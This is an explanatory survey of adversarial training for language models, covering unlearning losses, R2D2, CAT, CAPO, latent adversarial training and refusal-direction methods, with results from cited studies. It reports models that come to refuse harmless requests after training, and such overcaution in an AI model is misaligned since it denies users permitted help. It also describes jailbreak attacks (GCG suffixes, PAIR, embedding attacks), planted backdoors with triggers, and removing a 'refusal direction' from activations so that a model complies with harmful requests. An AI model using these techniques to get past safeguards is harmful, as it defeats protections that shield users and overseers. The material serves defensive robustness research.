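Gibberish is a problem for training because a model can represent it differently from ordinary language. Melamed and colleagues trained a linear classifier on a small number of a model's internal activations, and it separated prompts found by search from natural ones with high accuracy, even though the two kinds of prompt produced similar responses.

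Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse "What do you get when you mix red and yellow?" followed by gibberish. The model could learn not to name the colour, or it could learn to refuse any prompt that contains gibberish. Both would lower the training loss, but in the second case the model would still answer an ordinary rewording of the question. In the competition, the prompts that entrants found produced the right texts but resembled the planted triggers no more than random sentences did. Many unrelated prompts can therefore lead to the same response, and training on the few that a search finds may not remove the others.

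A developer can add a penalty for improbable text to the loss so that the search favours more natural prompts. In the 2023 experiments, the penalised search produced a worse match than the unpenalised search on 70% of prompts, but it beat GPT-4's guess on 81%.

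## Which training losses push an unwanted response down, and why do they overshoot?

Once a search has found a prompt that produces an unwanted response, the outer update has to change the weights to make that response unlikely. The simplest way is to take an ordinary training step on the unwanted text with the gradient's sign reversed. Researchers call this gradient ascent because it raises the cross-entropy loss instead of lowering it. This makes the response unlikely, but it has no stopping point, and if it runs for long enough the model can no longer write sensible text about anything.

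### A push that grows as the response disappears

A language model first computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns these scores $z_j$ into probabilities, so an unwanted token with score $z$ has probability $p = e^{z}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Gradient ascent minimises $\log p$, which equals $z - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Its derivative with respect to the token's own score is

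$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z} = 1 - p.$$

Each step lowers the token's score in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the token. The push is therefore only 0.01 when the model is almost certain to produce the token ($p = 0.99$), but grows to 0.99 when the token is already unlikely ($p = 0.01$). The loss also has no minimum, because every tenfold cut in $p$ lowers $\log p$ by the same amount, whether from 100% to 10% or from 1% to 0.1%.

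Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, used a loss with the opposite behaviour. Their aim was to stop language models from repeating themselves. When a model always chose its most probable next token, 43% of the short word sequences in its text were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. For each token that would be a repeat, they minimised the unlikelihood loss

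$$-\log(1 - p), \qquad \text{with derivative} \quad \frac{\partial}{\partial z}\big[-\log(1-p)\big] = p.$$

| Probability of the unwanted token | Push under gradient ascent | Push under unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |

Gradient ascent became popular anyway. *Large Language Model Unlearning* (2023) recommended it for developers who have examples of bad answers but none of good ones. It argued that gradient ascent on the bad examples was almost guaranteed to stop the model from producing them. Unlikelihood can also work from bad examples alone, although Welleck and colleagues combined it with ordinary training on the correct next token.

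### Where the removed probability goes

Probabilities must add up to 1, so lowering the unwanted token's probability raises the total probability of the other tokens. Neither loss specifies which of them should gain. Gradient ascent raises every other token's score in proportion to its current probability, which favours the one that is already most likely.

Suppose a model has just written "The colour is" and has four possible next tokens, with the probability of "orange" already down to 1%. The table shows the effect of one step of size 1 on the scores.

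| Next token | Before | After gradient ascent | After unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a" | 0.600 | 0.683 | 0.601 |
| "not" | 0.300 | 0.253 | 0.300 |
| "bright" | 0.090 | 0.062 | 0.090 |
| "orange" | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.010 |

Gradient ascent lowered the probability of "orange" by less than one percentage point but raised that of "a" by more than eight. Most of that gain came from "not" and "bright", which were not targets. The unlikelihood step changed almost nothing because "orange" had almost no probability left to remove.

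*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect. It proves that, in a simple softmax model, a gradient step that lowers one output's probability always raises the probability of the most likely alternative, and that the effect gets worse as the suppressed output becomes less likely. *SPS* (2026) describes the same effect in reinforcement learning, where lowering the probability of already rare tokens concentrated the model's answers on a few high-probability ones.

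In this example, a step changes the scores for a single prediction, but real training changes the shared weights, so a large push on one rare token also alters the scores for unrelated text. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) proves that, for a basic type of network, the scores become very large as gradient ascent approaches its goal, and the weights and gradients can grow without limit.

The unwanted text is also mostly made of harmless words. Gradient ascent on "The colour is orange" lowers the probability of "The", "colour" and "is" as well as "orange", and the model needs the first three to say that the colour is blue. In *Forget the Token and Pixel*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that gradient ascent on whole outputs damaged both the model's knowledge of a concept and its general ability to produce coherent output. They studied models that handle images as well as text, and proposed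 applying gradient ascent only to the parts of the output that express the concept, with ordinary training on the rest.

### How quickly models deteriorate

The clearest measurements come from machine unlearning, which tries to make a model behave as if it had never trained on certain text. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (*Negative Preference Optimization*, 2024) tested gradient ascent on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. They trained Llama 2 7B Chat on all 200 authors, tried to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of them, and compared the result with a model never trained on the removed authors.

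With 1% removed, the model came closest to that ideal after six weight updates, then got drastically worse. With 5% removed, its score for general usefulness quickly fell to zero and it wrote gibberish. Stopping early would limit the damage, but the right moment differed between tasks and followed no clear pattern. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) reports a similar collapse. The loss on text the model was supposed to retain exploded within tens of steps, and its utility score fell to 0.000, so the paper left plain gradient ascent out of its main comparison of 14 methods.

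These experiments did not use adversarial prompts. Adversarial training with the same loss faces the same danger, since only the prompts are different.

### Making the push fade or stop

Zhang, Lin and colleagues proposed a loss that weakens the push as the response becomes rarer than it was at the start. They derived it from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the better one relative to the worse. Leaving out the better response gives negative preference optimisation (NPO). With $P_\theta$ for the probability of the whole unwanted response, and $P_{\text{ref}}$ for its probability under a frozen copy of the original model, the loss is

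$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{P_\theta}{P_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\beta}\right).$$

Its gradient is the gradient of $\log P_\theta$, as in gradient ascent, multiplied by a weight:

$$W = \frac{2P_\theta^{\beta}}{P_\theta^{\beta} + P_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}.$$

The weight starts at 1, whatever the response's original probability. With $\beta = 1$, it drops to 0.18 when the response becomes ten times less likely and to 0.02 when it becomes a hundred times less likely. A smaller $\beta$ makes the weight fall more slowly, which may suit long responses. If each of 20 tokens becomes ten times less likely, the whole response becomes $10^{20}$ times less likely, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the weight is then 0.02. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the method approaches gradient ascent.

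Zhang, Lin and colleagues proved that, in a simple classifier, the weights' distance from their starting point grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO. When they removed 10% of the authors in TOFU, NPO combined with training on the remaining authors was the only method they tested that achieved meaningful forgetting and kept most of the model's usefulness.

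Other researchers are less convinced that NPO solves the problem. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) lists both NPO and gradient ascent as causes of severe utility loss and of "I don't know" answers to questions the model should be able to answer. NPO also does not replace the inner search. When Xhonneux and colleagues applied it to unaltered requests, GCG's success rate did not change on Gemma. On Phi-3-Mini, a small model from Microsoft, it fell by 2.5 percentage points, which is one of the 40 test requests.

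A simpler remedy is a cut-off. The loss $\ell$ works normally until it falls to a chosen value $c$, and then almost stops mattering:

$$\ell_{\text{cut}} = \begin{cases} \ell & \text{if } \ell \ge c, \\ 0.999\,c + 0.001\,\ell & \text{if } \ell < c. \end{cases}$$

When $\log p$ falls below $c$, the gradient drops to a thousandth of its former strength. Xhonneux and colleagues used $c = -5$ for most models, which for a single token means a probability of about 0.7%. They added the cut-off after early experiments in which the term suppressing unwanted responses dominated training and models stopped answering harmless requests. The formula in their paper reverses the inequalities, but their description of the method matches the version here.

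*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) similarly weakens the push only once a response is very unlikely, since earlier pushes are still useful. *BLADE* (2026) instead spreads the model's prediction over many tokens, up to a chosen fraction $\tau$ of the greatest possible spread. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, its loss lies between 0 and $\tau \log V$. With 32,000 tokens and $\tau = 0.5$, the upper limit is about 5.2, whereas the loss in gradient ascent has no limit.

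### Holding ordinary behaviour in place

A loss that fades does less damage, but it doesn't repair any. Developers therefore usually add a term that preserves the model's behaviour on ordinary text. One option is a utility loss, which is ordinary training on good answers to harmless prompts. Another is a penalty on the KL divergence between the new model and the original:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{v} P_\theta(v \mid x)\,\log\frac{P_\theta(v \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x)}\right].$$

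Here $x$ is ordinary text, $v$ runs over the possible next tokens, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The utility loss and the KL penalty can move in opposite directions. Suppose the original model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and the new model gives them 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. If the example answer uses the first token, the utility loss falls from 0.51 to 0.22. The KL penalty rises from 0 to about 0.09, because the new model gives the other two tokens less probability. A KL penalty therefore suits a model that already behaves well, while a utility loss can also teach a model something new.

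Neither term reliably fixes gradient ascent. Zhang, Lin and colleagues combined gradient ascent with each term on TOFU, and neither combination achieved meaningful forgetting when the task was to forget 10% of the fictional authors. A term that preserves wanted behaviour also competes with the term that suppresses unwanted behaviour. When they raised the weight on retained authors from 0 to 2, NPO's forgetting improved, perhaps because the model kept the normal form of an answer and changed only the facts, but raising the weight from 2 to 5 made forgetting worse.

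### R2D2

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) combines these kinds of loss with a search over real tokens in a method called Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2). Xhonneux and colleagues describe it as the first adversarial training algorithm to make language models more robust against various attacks. An earlier attempt by Jain and colleagues (2023) trained on a fixed set of prompts, with poor results.

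Because a full GCG search is too slow for training, R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 prompts, each with a target response, and improves them a little at a time:

1. Draw 8 prompts at random from the pool.
2. Run 5 steps of GCG on each, against the current model, to make its target response more probable.
3. Compute the losses on the 8 updated prompts and on a batch of ordinary conversations.
4. Change the weights to lower the sum of the losses, and return the updated prompts to the pool.
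5. After every 50 weight updates, reset 20% of the pool, so that the prompts stay varied.

Over 500 updates, each place in the pool gets about 110 GCG steps on average, compared with the usual 500 for a full search, and the resets discard some of that progress. R2D2 therefore trains on fairly weak attacks, but the prompts adapt to the model as it changes. The run took 16 hours on eight A100 GPUs. Xhonneux and colleagues report larger settings from the released code, with 2,000 updates and 32 adversarial prompts per update, so the published description may not match the released version.

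The training loss has three terms. For an adversarial prompt $x$ with target response $\hat{y}$ and a fixed refusal $y$, the away and toward losses are

$$L_{\text{away}} = -\log\big(1 - P_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x)\big), \qquad L_{\text{toward}} = -\log P_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The away loss is the unlikelihood loss applied to a whole response. It does not specify where the removed probability should go, so the toward loss directs it to the refusal. If the target response has probability 0.5 and the refusal 0.3, the away loss is 0.69 and the toward loss is 1.20. If training changes these probabilities to 0.01 and 0.95, the losses fall to 0.01 and 0.05.

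The utility loss is ordinary training on UltraChat, a collection of harmless conversations. Without it, a model could refuse everything, because the other two losses are computed only on prompts that should get a refusal. According to Xhonneux and colleagues, Mazeika and colleagues found the utility loss necessary to prevent this. In R2D2, the utility loss also had to teach the model to answer, because R2D2 started from a version of Mistral 7B that had not yet been trained to hold conversations.

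The trained model, R2D2, gave the unwanted response to 5.9% of GCG attacks, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the most robust open models at the time. Zephyr 7B is a better comparison because it has the same base model and conversation data as R2D2. R2D2 was more robust than Zephyr against every attack, though the improvement was smaller for attacks unlike GCG. It scored 6.0 out of 10 for conversation on MT-Bench, compared with 6.5 for Mistral's own chat model. The utility loss kept R2D2 from refusing everything, but the model still refused many harmless requests.

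### A reference model instead of utility data

Training on a utility dataset may shift the model's answers on unrelated tasks, and developers have to choose how much of the data to use. Xhonneux and colleagues developed continuous adversarial training (CAT), which searches over perturbed embeddings, and used seven harmless examples for every harmful one. They also proposed CAPO, a variant that uses no utility data and instead compares the model with its original version.

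CAPO measures how far training has shifted the balance between the refusal $y$ and the unwanted response $\hat{y}$. With $\theta_0$ for the original weights and $\delta$ for the perturbation that the inner search found, the shift is

$$h = \log\frac{P_\theta(y \mid x + \delta)}{P_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{P_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x + \delta)}{P_{\theta_0}(\hat{y} \mid x)},$$

and the loss is

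$$L_{\text{CAPO}} = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

The paper prints a minus sign before the square, but this appears to be a mistake, because it would make training move $h$ away from its target. With $\beta = 0.25$ the target is 2, so the refusal has to become $e^2$, or about 7.4, times more likely relative to the unwanted response. If $h$ rises above 2, CAPO's gradient changes direction and brings it back, whereas NPO and the cut-off only weaken the push.

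The original model receives the prompt without the perturbation. Xhonneux and colleagues found that perturbing its input too made training with the DPO loss unstable. They suggest that the original model already gives the refusal roughly the right probability when the request is unaltered, which makes that probability a sensible standard for the new model under attack.

According to Xhonneux and colleagues, the loss implicitly keeps the new model close to the original in KL divergence, so it cannot collapse into refusing everything. But this protection is only indirect, because the formula contains no ordinary prompts and fixes only the balance between two responses, not the probability of either. Suppose the original model gave the refusal a probability of 0.20 and the unwanted response 0.40. New probabilities of 0.60 and 0.16 give $h \approx 2$, but so do 0.06 and 0.016, where the model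 nearly always writes something else. *Gradient-Gated DPO* describes the same weakness in preference training generally, where the preferred response, the rejected one and unrelated text can all become less likely at once.

After Phi-3-Mini was trained with CAPO, none of the GCG attacks on 40 requests succeeded, compared with 25% before training, and the model still answered 90% of a set of harmless requests. The version trained with CAT and utility data answered only 65% of them. Training with CAPO's loss but without the inner search for attacks did not make the model more robust, so the improvement came from training on attacks.

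Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) tested both methods with four types of harmful prompt in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*. On Mistral 7B, the prompts' average success rate was 44.1% against CAPO and 10.0% against CAT. On Llama 2 7B, it was close to zero against CAPO and 10.6% against CAT. They cut CAPO's rate on Mistral to 20.6% by giving more weight in training to the examples with the highest loss. A reference model can therefore replace utility data without a collapse, but it does not always produce the more robust model.

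### The fading loss did worse in one experiment

Xhonneux and colleagues tried the fading loss $-\log(1-p)$ as the away loss in CAT, and the balance between robustness and utility was considerably worse than with $\log p$ and a cut-off. They could not find any settings that gave a robust model that was still somewhat useful. In theory, the fading loss should suit adversarial training, because its push disappears when the response is rare and returns if the next search makes the response likely again.

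The cut-off explains part of the conflict. Gradient ascent is criticised because it never stops pushing the response down, but the cut-off almost stops it. A comparison with plain $\log p$, without the cut-off, might have given a different result.

The length of the response may explain more. If the fading loss applies to the whole response, as in R2D2's formula, the push on the score of its $i$-th token is

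$$\frac{P}{1-P}\,(1 - p_i),$$

where $P$ is the probability of the whole response and $p_i$ that of the token. Take a response of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5. The whole response has a probability of about one in a million, so the push on each token is about 0.0000005, compared with 0.5 under $\log P$. The loss has almost stopped working even though every token still has an even chance. Small changes in wording could then produce much the same unwanted answer. This explanation would not apply to a version that computes the loss separately for each token, as Welleck and colleagues did.

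Xhonneux and colleagues gave no figures for this experiment and acknowledged that more thorough tuning might improve their results. R2D2 had already produced a more robust model with the fading form, though it used a different search and the model refused many requests unnecessarily. Later work on continuous training has nevertheless tended to keep $\log p$. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) compares the two objectives and builds its method on CAT's objective, as Zhang, Birrell and colleagues do in their version with utility data.

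## Can training use perturbed embeddings and hidden states instead of text?

A user can attack a language model only with text, but a developer can directly change the model's embeddings and activations during training. The search for attacks during training can therefore be continuous, as it is for images. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) searches over small changes to the prompt's embeddings, and latent adversarial training (LAT) searches over changes to the activations of later layers. Both need far less computation than a search over tokens. Both have also made models more robust to text attacks, even though the vectors they train on generally don't correspond to any text. Researchers only partly understand why this robustness carries over to text.

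### Moving every embedding a little

CAT starts from a written request and keeps all its tokens in place. For a request with tokens $v_1, \dots, v_n$ and embeddings $E(v_i)$, the model receives

$$E(v_1) + \delta_1, \;\dots,\; E(v_n) + \delta_n, \qquad \lVert \delta_i \rVert_2 \le \varepsilon \text{ for every } i.$$

Each embedding can move anywhere within a ball of radius $\varepsilon$. Xhonneux and colleagues set this radius as a fraction of the average length of the model's embeddings. Their main text gives fractions between 5% and 10%, but their list of settings has 30% for two of the models. In the three-token example, with A at 0, B at 0.5 and C at 2, the average length is about 0.83. A 10% ball around A has a radius of about 0.08, so it contains neither B nor C.

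Suppose the request is "What do you get when you mix red and yellow?" and the unwanted response $\hat{y}$ is "The colour is orange". One round of training works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the log-probability of $\hat{y}$ with respect to every embedding in the request.
2. Move every coordinate of every embedding by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction of its sign, $\delta^{t+1} = \delta^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta \log P_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x + \delta^t)\big)$.
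3. Return any embedding that has left its ball to the permitted set.
4. Repeat these three steps until the search has taken ten steps.
5. Hold the perturbed embeddings fixed and update the weights with the away, toward and utility losses.

Perturbing embeddings or hidden states is nearly the same procedure as projected gradient descent (PGD) on images, with no candidate tokens to test and no need to round the result to the nearest token. As with pixels, tiny changes to thousands of values can add up to a large effect.

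### The cost compared with R2D2

Xhonneux and colleagues counted the forward and backward passes in their two methods and in R2D2, which trains on prompts found by GCG.

| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward passes per adversarial example | 2,565 | 10 | 10 |
| Backward passes per adversarial example | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Weight updates | 2,000 | 780 | 360 |
| Total passes in training | 165,632,000 | 234,000 | 552,960 |
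| Seconds per update, on one A100 | 1,567.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

At these speeds, training would take about 36 days with R2D2 and 42 minutes with CAT. The search accounts for more than 99% of R2D2's passes but about half of CAT's, so a faster search could cut CAT's training time by at most about half.

The paper's headline figure of 299 times less computation is for CAPO, the variant without utility data, relative to R2D2. By the same totals, CAT uses about 708 times less computation than R2D2. Both figures use the larger R2D2 settings from the released code. With the smaller settings in Mazeika and colleagues' paper, the GCG search would take about 10.3 million passes, still 44 times CAT's total.

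Counting passes also overstates the saving in GPU time, because a GPU can test many of GCG's candidates in parallel. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, trained a model with perturbations to its embeddings and hidden layers, using over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer GPU-hours. Even so, the computation required is no longer a serious obstacle. Fu and Wang report that CAT took between 13 and 17 minutes on each of five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

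### Results against text attacks

Xhonneux and colleagues attacked each model with real text, using test requests from HarmBench. The table compares two attacks. GCG adds a string of tokens to the request, while PAIR uses another language model to rewrite it repeatedly.

| Model | GCG before CAT | GCG after CAT | PAIR before CAT | PAIR after CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 70% | 5% | 27.5% | 15% |
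| Phi-3-Mini | 25% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.5% | 17.5% | 90% | 77.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.5% | 5% | 0% | 0% |

The test used only 40 requests, but GCG's success fell too much and too consistently for this to be chance. But CAT made no difference to rewritten requests on Phi-3-Mini and little on Mistral, so the protection carried over much better to added strings of tokens than to new wording.

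The improvement against GCG seems to come from the perturbations, because training with CAPO's loss but without them changed the number of successful GCG attacks by only one on each of two models. Xhonneux and colleagues did not repeat this test with CAT's losses. They also did not try random perturbations of the same size, so the experiment shows that some perturbation is necessary but not that it must be adversarial.

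A shorter search worked surprisingly well. With CAPO on Gemma, training against a single large step cut GCG's success rate from 70% to 7.5%, compared with 17.5% after training against ten steps. In image classifiers, one-step training with the same perturbation size left networks defenceless against PGD. However, the Gemma experiment was preliminary and tested only GCG, which does not search the ball that the model trained on, as PGD does for images. A stronger embedding attack might have exposed the same weakness.

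Xhonneux and colleagues also suggest that embedding attacks could replace GCG in testing. Across a set of Gemma models trained with different CAPO settings, they found a correlation of 0.99 between the losses under the two kinds of attack. They don't state how many models they compared, but the reported p-value of 0.0075 is consistent only with four. With seven models, the number in a related comparison, the p-value would have been about 0.00002. All the models were versions of one base model, so the result is weak evidence about whether an embedding attack can rank models from different families.

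### Perturbing hidden layers

LAT applies the same idea to activations deeper in the network. The rationale is that a model's input can vary in an enormous number of ways, most of them irrelevant to its answer, while later layers represent the text in a more compressed and abstract form. A failure may need a very specific prompt, but a small change to the activations may be enough to trigger the same internal process. Developers could then train against the failure without knowing any prompt that causes it.

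Let $f$ be the part of the model up to some layer and $g$ the rest, so that $f(x)$ is the set of activations that the prompt $x$ produces. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, used an untargeted search, which makes the good response $y$ as unlikely as possible:

$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} \; -\log P_g\big(y \mid f(x) + \delta\big).$$

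The outer update then trains the model to give the good response despite the perturbation. The search does not need an example of the failure, which helps when nobody knows what the failure is. But the perturbation it finds may just make the model incoherent, since making almost any other text more likely lowers the probability of $y$.

They tested this on backdoors, which are responses that a model has learned to give when the prompt contains a particular trigger. They planted eight in Llama 2 7B Chat, each with a keyword as its trigger and a nonsensical string as its response, then trained the model further on 10,000 acceptable examples that contained no triggers. During this training they perturbed either the embeddings or the hidden states at the fourth of the model's 32 layers.

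LAT removed the same backdoors better than embedding perturbations did with one set of training conversations, but less well with another. In some runs, training with LAT, embedding perturbations or even random perturbations made the backdoors stronger. Casper and colleagues note that Hubinger and colleagues had found a similar effect in 2024, when adversarial training strengthened a backdoor that made a model misbehave if the prompt gave the year as 2024.

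The benefit of LAT was also much clearer for images than for text. Casper and colleagues scored each method by how much it improved the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and robustness. On an image classifier facing new types of attack, LAT's improvement was 68% greater than that of ordinary adversarial training. On a text classifier for detecting descriptions of injuries, its advantage over embedding perturbations was about 1%.

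### Aiming at the unwanted response

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the untargeted search with a targeted one, which makes a chosen unwanted response as likely as possible:

$$\min_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} \; -\log P_g\big(\hat{y} \mid f(x) + \delta\big).$$

They perturbed four layers spaced through the network and optimised the four perturbations together, each with its own size limit. They changed only the activations at the prompt's tokens, because the search for perturbations and the weight update use different responses to the same prompt. In their tests of attacks on safety training, untargeted LAT did about as well as targeted LAT against some attacks and much worse against others, which suggests that the target matters.

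To test backdoor removal, they took five models in which other researchers had planted a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests. They trained each one to prefer harmless responses, using DPO either alone or with targeted LAT, on prompts that did not contain the trigger. A reward model then scored the responses, with higher scores for safer ones. Complete figures for four of the backdoors show the pattern:

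| Backdoor | With trigger, before training | With trigger, after DPO | With trigger, after DPO and LAT | Without trigger, after DPO and LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 4.33 |
| 2 | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| 3 | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| 4 | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

On the fifth model, DPO alone made the backdoor slightly stronger, while adding LAT again removed most of its effect. These results are much better than those of untargeted LAT, and the training never used the triggers. However, the triggers still lowered the trained models' scores by 1.1 to 3.9 points, so some of the backdoors' effect remained. Sheshadri and colleagues also knew roughly what the backdoors did, and they aimed the search at harmful text of the same general kind. That knowledge would not have helped with a backdoor whose response was an arbitrary string, as in the untargeted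 experiments.

They hoped LAT would remove the internal mechanisms behind an unwanted response, whereas ordinary fine-tuning often only suppresses the response. Their unlearning experiments partly support this. In one, they tried to make Llama 2 7B Chat forget the Harry Potter books, then tested it with prompts that included summaries of the plot. The original model had a familiarity score of 0.575. Unlearning lowered this to 0.116 without LAT and 0.039 with it.

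In another experiment, the researchers removed specialised biology and cybersecurity knowledge from models, then retrained each model on just two examples for up to 20 steps. On average, this recovered 74.7% of the lost performance in models trained without LAT and 59.9% in models trained with it. So LAT made the knowledge harder to recover, but much of it was still easy to restore. LAT was also hard to configure because the results depended on the data, the layers and the size of the perturbation.

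### Acting on known representations

CAT and LAT run a new search for every training example. Zou and colleagues' circuit breakers avoid that search by working with internal states already known to matter. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) describes the method as steering harmful internal states towards nonsensical text. If a prompt leads to one of those states, the response should break down however the prompt is worded, even if the model does not recognise it as an attack.

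RMU is one of the unlearning methods that Sheshadri and colleagues combined with LAT. It trains the model to turn one layer's activations for unwanted text into a fixed random vector, and to leave that layer's activations for other text unchanged. Later layers then receive no useful information about the unwanted text.

Other methods use the refusal direction, a direction in the activations that goes with refusing a request. Developers can estimate it by subtracting the average activations on prompts that the model answers from the average on prompts that it refuses. Adding this vector $r$ to the activations for a harmless request can make the model refuse it. Removing the vector's contribution from the activations $h$ can make the model comply with a request that it would otherwise refuse:

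$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}\, r.$$

For example, if $h = (3, 4)$ and $r = (1, 0)$, then $h' = (0, 4)$. Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models to keep refusing with this direction removed, a method they named ReFAT. ReFAT resembles LAT, but it computes the perturbation with a formula instead of searching for it, since the developer already knows a perturbation that disables refusal.

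Coalson and Hong argue that a model trained this way may still rely on too few directions. Their method finds a refusal direction, removes it, trains the model to refuse without it, and then looks for the direction the model now uses. It repeats this ten times, each time removing every direction found so far. Removal changes an activation $h$ to $h - QQ^\top h$, where the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span those directions. The training also includes a KL penalty on ordinary prompts.

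Removing all the earlier directions together during training was essential. After training Llama 3 8B this way, Coalson and Hong removed all ten directions at once, and the model complied with only 1% of harmful requests. When each training round removed only the latest direction, the model also learned several directions that could cause a refusal, but removing them all at once raised compliance from 0% to 97%.

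Across five models and six types of text attack, the average attack success rate was 1.6% with their method, 2.1% with LAT and 4.5% with CAT. The difference from LAT was just within the margin of error. However, an attack that reverses the order of words still succeeded on 21.5% of requests to Gemma 2 9B with their method, compared with none with LAT. On Llama 3 8B, the last five directions were almost inactive on harmful prompts, so the model may have refused in ways that a direction cannot describe.

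### Why should robustness to these vectors carry over to text?

The min-max objective does not guarantee robustness to prompts whose embeddings lie outside the small ball used in training, and a ball as small as CAT's usually contains no prompt except the original. A prompt found by GCG has extra tokens, so it is not in the ball. CAT also does not make a model robust to arbitrary embeddings. When Xhonneux and colleagues removed the limit on perturbation size, embedding attacks succeeded on all their trained models.

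One possible explanation is that text attacks and perturbations exploit the same internal weakness. Coalson and Hong found that six types of text attack all reduced the activity of the refusal direction, by up to 83%. Removing that direction by hand also disabled refusal in the four models they tested. If a perturbation to the embeddings disables refusal in a similar way, a model that learns to withstand it should also become more robust to text attacks. This would fit the results, but Coalson and Hong measured only the text attacks, not CAT's perturbations.

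Fu and Wang offer a mathematical explanation based on in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt. In their simplified version, a prompt contains $N$ pairs of an input $x_i$ and an output $y_i$, followed by a new input. Each output is $y_i = w \cdot x_i$, where $w$ is hidden from the model and changes from prompt to prompt. If the inputs are one-dimensional and the prompt contains the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6) followed by the input 4, then $w = 3$ and the right answer is 12.

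The model is a linear transformer with a single attention layer, no softmax, and an embedding matrix $W$ that multiplies each input. Adversarial training perturbs every embedded example $W x_i$ by up to $\varepsilon$ to increase the squared error of the answer. The later attack instead perturbs the last $M$ of the original inputs by up to $\rho$, to imitate a suffix. The theorem therefore connects training on perturbed embeddings to attacks on the input.

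Fu and Wang could not solve this training problem exactly, so they replaced its loss with a simpler upper bound and found the model that minimises that. They then proved that the model's expected error under the suffix attack is at most

$$O\!\left(\frac{\left(1 + M\rho^2/N^2\right)\sum_{i=1}^{d} \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \varepsilon^4}\right) + O(1).$$

Here $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_d$ are the singular values of $W$, the factors by which it stretches vectors in different directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest. The notation $O(\cdot)$ omits constant factors. Since $\varepsilon$ appears only in the denominator, training with a larger ball lowers the bound on the error from attacks on the input.

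If the singular values are 1, 2 and 3, and we ignore the factor that describes the attack, the fraction is 98 with no perturbation, 49 with $\varepsilon = 1$ and about 5.8 with $\varepsilon = 2$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the radius in Fu and Wang's own experiments, it falls by less than 0.001%, because the radius is raised to the fourth power. Real embedding matrices have different singular values, but the example shows that the theorem can be true without explaining why a small radius has a large effect.

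The bound also has a constant term that no choice of $\varepsilon$ reduces, so it cannot show that the error becomes small. It is only an upper limit, and the actual error might change differently as the radius grows. Experiments do not settle how it changes either. Xhonneux and colleagues report in their main text that a larger radius made models more robust and less useful, as the theory would suggest, but the figures in their appendix show the opposite.

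The biggest gap between this theory and real models is that its inputs are continuous. Both the training and the attack move vectors by limited distances, and nothing in the proof corresponds to replacing one token with another. If each input were a one-hot vector, a swap would move it by $\sqrt{2}$ and shift the embedding by the distance between the two tokens' embeddings, which is usually much more than a CAT ball allows. The theory also covers a model with one layer instead of dozens, and an attack that makes a numerical prediction less accurate instead of one that obtains a particular response. Fu and Wang argue that linear attention is worth studying because it shares useful properties with the attention in real models, but the theorem does not extend to those models.

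### A regulariser from the theory, and shorter attacks in training

The bound suggests a way to improve CAT. It is lowest when the singular values are neither very large nor very small, so Fu and Wang added a penalty on their spread to the training loss:

$$\beta \sum_{i=1}^{d} \left(\sigma_i - \bar{\sigma}\right)^2,$$

where $\bar{\sigma}$ is their average and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Changing the values in the example from 1, 2 and 3 to 2, 2 and 2 lowers the sum from 2 to 0. With $\varepsilon = 1$, it also cuts the fraction in the bound from 49 to about 2.8.

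Results across six models were mixed. The penalty lowered GCG's success rate on Llama 2 7B from 23.6% to 15.6%, with little change in the quality of ordinary answers. On Vicuna 7B, GCG's success rate rose from 12.6% to 16.4%, but the share of answers that a judge preferred to those of an older model rose from 37% to 65%. On Llama 3.1 8B, that share fell from 46% to 30%, while GCG's success rate changed by one percentage point.

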